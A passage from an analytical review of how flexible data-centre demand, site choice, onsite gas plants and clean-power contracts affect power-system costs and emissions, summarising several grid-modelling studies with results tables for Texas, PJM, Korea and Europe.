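Flexible demand lowers the cost of the power system by 3–5% in all three regions, but its effect on emissions varies between them because it helps both renewables and coal. Moving demand into windy and sunny hours makes new wind and solar farms more profitable. It also evens out the demand that other plants have to meet, which suits coal plants because they are slow and expensive to turn up and down.

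In Texas the first effect is stronger. Developers build more wind farms, coal plants close, and flexibility cuts emissions by slightly more than data-centre growth adds. In the Mid-Atlantic, work moves first to sunny hours, then, once there is no spare solar or wind power left, to hours when coal plants can produce more. Some coal plants still close, but the rest run at an average of 59% of capacity instead of 50%. Flexibility adds 12 million tonnes of emissions to the 47 million from growth. The paper's introduction gives an emissions rise of up to 3% in both the Mid-Atlantic and the West, but its results table gives a 4.2% rise for the Mid-Atlantic and a small fall for the West.

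Across the three regions, flexibility cuts emissions by 50 million tonnes, about a third of the 148 million that data-centre growth adds. This is far more than one would expect from Google's experiment or the scheduling simulations. All of the net saving comes from Texas. Senga and colleagues tested how the saving depends on their assumptions.

| Assumption | Texas | Mid-Atlantic | West |
|---|---|---|---|
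| Main case | −38.5% | +4.2% | −1.8% |
| Developers build only 60% of the cheapest amount of wind and solar | −31.6% | +5.2% | +0.7% |
| No coal plant closes | −3.3% | +4.5% | +0.2% |
| More power lines within each region | −48.1% | +2.3% | −3.2% |
| Carbon price of $10 a tonne | −16.3% | −4.1% | −5.1% |
| Carbon price of $190 a tonne | −24.3% | −9.2% | −5.6% |

The Texas saving depends almost entirely on coal plants closing. If they all stay open, flexibility raises the combined emissions of the three regions by 9 million tonnes. The saving also depends on cheap renewables. When the researchers raised the modelled cost of wind and solar in Texas by 30%, the two sources' share of generation fell to 21%, and flexibility increased emissions by up to 5%.

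With a carbon price, flexibility lowers emissions everywhere, but the price itself causes most of the reduction. At $10 a tonne, Mid-Atlantic emissions fall by 34% before data centres shift any demand, and flexibility cuts the remainder by a further 4%. Such a large response to a small price also shows that several mixes of plants cost nearly the same in this model, so modest changes in the inputs can produce large changes in emissions.

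The model makes optimistic assumptions about how quickly a grid can change: a single planner knows the weather and demand for the whole year, developers can build without limit by 2030, and data centres can delay work at no cost. In practice, developers wait years for turbines and grid connections. Existing coal plants can run more without any construction, so that increase could happen before new wind farms reduce emissions.

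*Shift or curtail* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) models South Korea and PJM, the grid that covers most of the Mid-Atlantic region, up to 2038. In its main case, 30% of data-centre demand is fixed, 50% can move in time or between sites, and data centres can cut the remaining 20% at short notice. By 2038, this flexibility lowers the cost of the power system by 6.0% in PJM and 2.5% in Korea. About two-thirds of the saving comes from lower demand in the few hours when supply is tightest. As a result, PJM needs 44 GW less new gas capacity, and Korea needs 6 GW less battery capacity.

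With no limit on carbon, PJM's emissions in 2038 rise by 33%, because coal plants replace the output of the missing gas plants. In the model, Korea has a national carbon cap, and its data centres move work into sunny midday hours. A binding cap sets total emissions, so flexibility makes the cap cheaper to meet without lowering emissions further.

Khanal and colleagues also found that nearly all the value of moving work between sites in PJM comes from state renewable energy requirements. Several states require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources, so moving demand between states changes how much renewable power suppliers must buy. Moving work hardly relieves crowded power lines or lowers the cost of energy.

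A 2026 study by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing of Duke University was more favourable about emissions. According to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, data centres that disconnect from the grid in the most expensive 1–2% of hours would reduce the construction of new gas plants by up to 15%, or about 12 GW. If half of their demand were flexible, nearly half of the new gas capacity would be unnecessary. Ross said that emissions could rise in the short term but that flexibility would "fairly unequivocally" lower them later. The American Public Power Association reports that the study found this later reduction even without incentives for clean electricity.

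Ross and Ewing agree with Khanal and colleagues that flexibility leads to fewer new gas plants, but they disagree about what replaces them. In the Duke study it is mostly renewables, and in the PJM model it is existing coal plants. The MIT results also depend on what replaces the gas plants. Coal plants may well stay open longer in PJM than the Duke study implies, because the grid is short of capacity. Its last two auctions for future capacity reached the maximum price and still fell more than 6 GW short of what the operator considers necessary for reliability.

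### How flexibility makes room for growth

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by Duke researchers, produced the most widely cited estimate in this field. It calculated how much new demand American grids could take without new power plants if the new customers accepted brief cutbacks.

The study used nine years of hourly demand data from 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand matched in their areas. Together they cover 95% of the country's peak demand. The team added a constant new load to every hour and cut it back whenever total demand would otherwise have exceeded the area's highest recorded peak for that season. They then increased the new load until the cutbacks reached a chosen share of the electricity it could use in a year without them.

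| Share of the new load's electricity cut | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cutback | Average length of a cutback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The grid has this much room because demand averages only 53% of its peak. The cutbacks are also shallow, with new customers keeping at least half of their power in 88% of the affected hours.

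The estimate leaves out the limits of power lines and the time plants need to start up or change output, and Norris and colleagues say it is not an accurate measure of how much load a grid can add. But they also ignored the reserve that utilities keep above their highest peak, which makes the figures too low. PJM could take 18 GW of new load at cutbacks of 0.5%, but much of its growth is in northern Virginia, where the local lines may not carry that much more power.

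Senga and colleagues cite the Duke estimate as a sign that modest flexibility could "offset" most of the growth in American data centres without a new power plant. They mean that existing plants could supply the growth. By the definition used here, flexibility offsets almost none of it. A 98 GW load that cut its annual use by 0.5% would save about 4 TWh a year and still use about 854 TWh, twice what the IEA expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

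Most of the extra electricity would come from fossil fuels, because wind, solar and nuclear plants already run nearly whenever they can, while many gas and coal plants stand idle for much of the year. If gas plants supplied all 854 TWh, they would emit about 420 million tonnes, more than the 350 million the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2035. Nobody expects data centres to use the full 854 TWh by then. The IEA projects that their American demand will grow by the equivalent of a steady 23 GW by 2030.

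A data centre can also be flexible without computing less. A grid operator sees only how much power a site draws, so the site can meet a request by starting its own generators. The definitions used by Duke and by Khanal and colleagues both allow this. The site then burns its own fuel, usually in less efficient equipment than a power station's, and emissions in those hours may rise.

Regulators are still deciding which customers must accept cutbacks. A 2025 law in Texas requires large users to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely, and to cut their demand in emergencies. PJM proposed that new large users that did not bring their own power supply be cut off before other customers, but the federal regulator rejected that plan in October 2026.

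### Choosing the site

A company can reschedule work every hour, but its choice of site determines which grid the servers use and how hard the cooling has to work for as long as the building stands. Unlike spatial shifting, siting doesn't require keeping servers idle to receive work.

*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much location matters for AI servers in the United States between 2024 and 2030. It combines projected server numbers with a model of how each part of the grid will develop. In the baseline, companies place new servers in the same states as their present large data centres. One alternative scenario moves the servers to the quarter of locations with the lowest emissions per unit of electricity, and another moves them to the quarter with the highest.

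| Factor | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Location | −49% | +90% |
| How fast the grid gets cleaner | −15% | +20% |
| Cooling and server use | −11% | +12% |

Location has by far the largest effect on emissions, which are nearly four times as high in the worst places as in the best. In the baseline, the servers emit 186 million tonnes over the seven years. Siting them in the best locations would avoid 92 million tonnes of that, cleaner grids 25 million and efficiency 21 million.

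Xiao and colleagues recommend building data centres in Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota, which have plenty of wind and sun and suffer less from water shortages than many western states. Water changes the ranking because about 71% of the servers' water use takes place at power plants, and hydropower reservoirs lose a lot to evaporation. Oregon and Washington therefore have a high water footprint, even though their power is low-carbon.

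The 49% is probably more than companies could achieve, because moving many servers to places with clean electricity would change the grids there. Under the recommended strategy, Texas would have to supply an extra 74–178 TWh a year for AI servers, while all its renewable plants now produce 139 TWh a year. If new wind and solar farms did not keep pace, gas plants would supply much of the difference. Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota have few data centres, and their internet connections may not be good enough for AI services.

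Even so, siting can reduce emissions growth year after year because companies choose a site for every new building, whereas shifting work saves a share of emissions only once. If each new data centre emitted half as much as the forecast assumes and emissions from existing ones did not change, emissions growth would fall from 11.2% a year to about 5.6%. Emissions would still rise, but more slowly for as long as companies could find clean sites.

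### Where companies are building

Companies are mostly building elsewhere, with most of the projected growth on the fossil-heavy grids of the United States and China. Within the United States, northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of very large data centres, and PJM expects data centres to cause most of its growth in peak demand over the next decade. In two of the models, flexibility can raise emissions on PJM's grid. Khanal and colleagues report that about 60% of Korea's data centres were in the capital region in 2024, although the grid there is crowded and the government offers incentives to build in other regions.

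Texas is an exception because it is popular with developers and among the best places in Xiao's ranking. But connection requests far exceed the state's record demand, so its present power mix is a poor guide to what would supply all the new sites.

Companies that cannot get a grid connection quickly are turning to gas plants on their own sites. The IEA estimates that 15–27 GW of onsite gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have proposed 70 GW, of which 5.6 GW is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, currentclimatedp's newsletter on the IEA's report. The IEA tracked American projects by satellite and found that about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

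The IEA calculates that a data centre with an onsite power plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in the AI servers' demand. A data centre that needs 1 GW would have to buy 1.3 to 1.7 GW of equipment at a time when gas turbines are scarce.

If 15–27 GW of onsite plants ran at half their capacity on average, they would produce 66–118 TWh a year. At 490 g per kilowatt-hour, they would emit roughly 32–58 million tonnes a year, compared with about 180 million tonnes now from all the world's data centres. The IEA's forecast of gas use probably already includes these plants, so their emissions should not be added to its total.

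An onsite gas plant also removes most of the benefit of carbon-aware scheduling. Its carbon intensity is a third above the American average and about the same at noon and at midnight, so delaying work doesn't lower emissions. The operator could still cut emissions by sending work to another site, but that would leave both expensive servers and a paid-for power plant idle.

Flexibility could lower emissions by making onsite gas plants unnecessary. If a company would otherwise build its own gas plant, a grid connection that occasionally requires it to use less power is probably cleaner, at least on a grid that is adding wind and solar. If the company would otherwise wait for a normal connection, starting earlier adds emissions. None of the grid models above includes the choice between building a gas plant and waiting, although it may affect emissions more than the hours in which the servers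 run.

### When clean-power contracts add supply

Technology companies rely heavily on renewable power contracts to offset emissions from the grids they build on. They signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. A contract's effect on emissions depends mainly on whether the plant would have run without it.

Suppose a grid produces 100 TWh a year, 40 TWh from wind and 60 TWh from gas. A new data centre uses 10 TWh a year and signs a contract to buy that amount from the existing wind farms. The wind farms produce no more than before, so gas plants supply the extra 10 TWh and emissions rise by 4.9 million tonnes a year. Under market-based accounting, the company can still report zero emissions from its electricity. The contract only reassigns wind power from other customers to the company, so the other customers'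 power goes from 60% gas to 70% gas.

If the company instead pays for a new wind farm that produces 10 TWh, gas output over the year does not have to rise. The farm will not always produce power when the data centre needs it, but its surplus replaces gas power that other customers would have used, as long as the grid can use that surplus. On a grid that already curtails wind on windy nights, some of the farm's output would be wasted, while gas plants would still supply the data centre on calm days.

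Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a contract resembles. A developer might have built the wind farm anyway and sold its power to a utility, particularly where state law already requires more renewable power. Contracts for plants that do not yet exist are more likely to add supply, but only if someone builds the plants. Modern Power Systems reports that technology companies have helped increase agreements for small nuclear reactors from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. These deals are conditional, and the technology is still entering the market.

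A stricter approach is to match every hour of consumption with carbon-free power. Riepin, Brown and Zavala (2024), in *Spatio-temporal load shifting for truly clean computing*, modelled companies that do this in Europe with wind, solar and batteries. The plants had to be new and in the same electricity market zone as the data centre. Power produced when the data centre did not need it could not count towards the target.

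Matching a steady load of 100 MW with wind and solar power in every hour takes about 900 MW of capacity in Denmark and 1,300 MW in Germany or Portugal, plus batteries, because the plants have to cover calm and dark periods. In Germany, the power costs €215 per MWh, about three times the 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier. This would raise the total cost of AI computing by only about 14%, because electricity is a small part of it. AI companies could probably afford this, but finding land and grid connections for nine to thirteen times as much wind and solar capacity as the data centre uses would be harder.

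Flexible work lowers the cost per MWh, which in Germany falls to €195 when 10% of the load can move and to €137 when 40% can. Across 56 combinations of three European countries, each extra percentage point of flexible load saved about €1.29 per MWh. Work moved between sites in three patterns. A Danish site sent work to sunnier Portugal in summer and received work in winter, when Denmark has more wind. Sites more than 300–400 km apart could exchange work because their wind rises and falls at different times. Sites far apart from east to west could exchange work to use the sun at different hours.

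Riepin and colleagues leave out the cost of the servers that receive the moved work. In their model, a site with 10% flexibility must sometimes run 10% above its normal load. For a 100 MW data centre, that means 10 MW of spare capacity, which would cost $400–500 million at the IEA's price for an advanced AI site. The flexibility would save about €17.5 million a year on German electricity. It therefore pays only if a company already has idle servers.

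Because the plants must be new and local, the company's own plants and batteries supply the data centre, so shifting computing work cannot just move a gas plant's output to another hour or grid. Google and Microsoft have both set goals of hourly matching for 2030, though Google's carbon-free share slipped in 2025.
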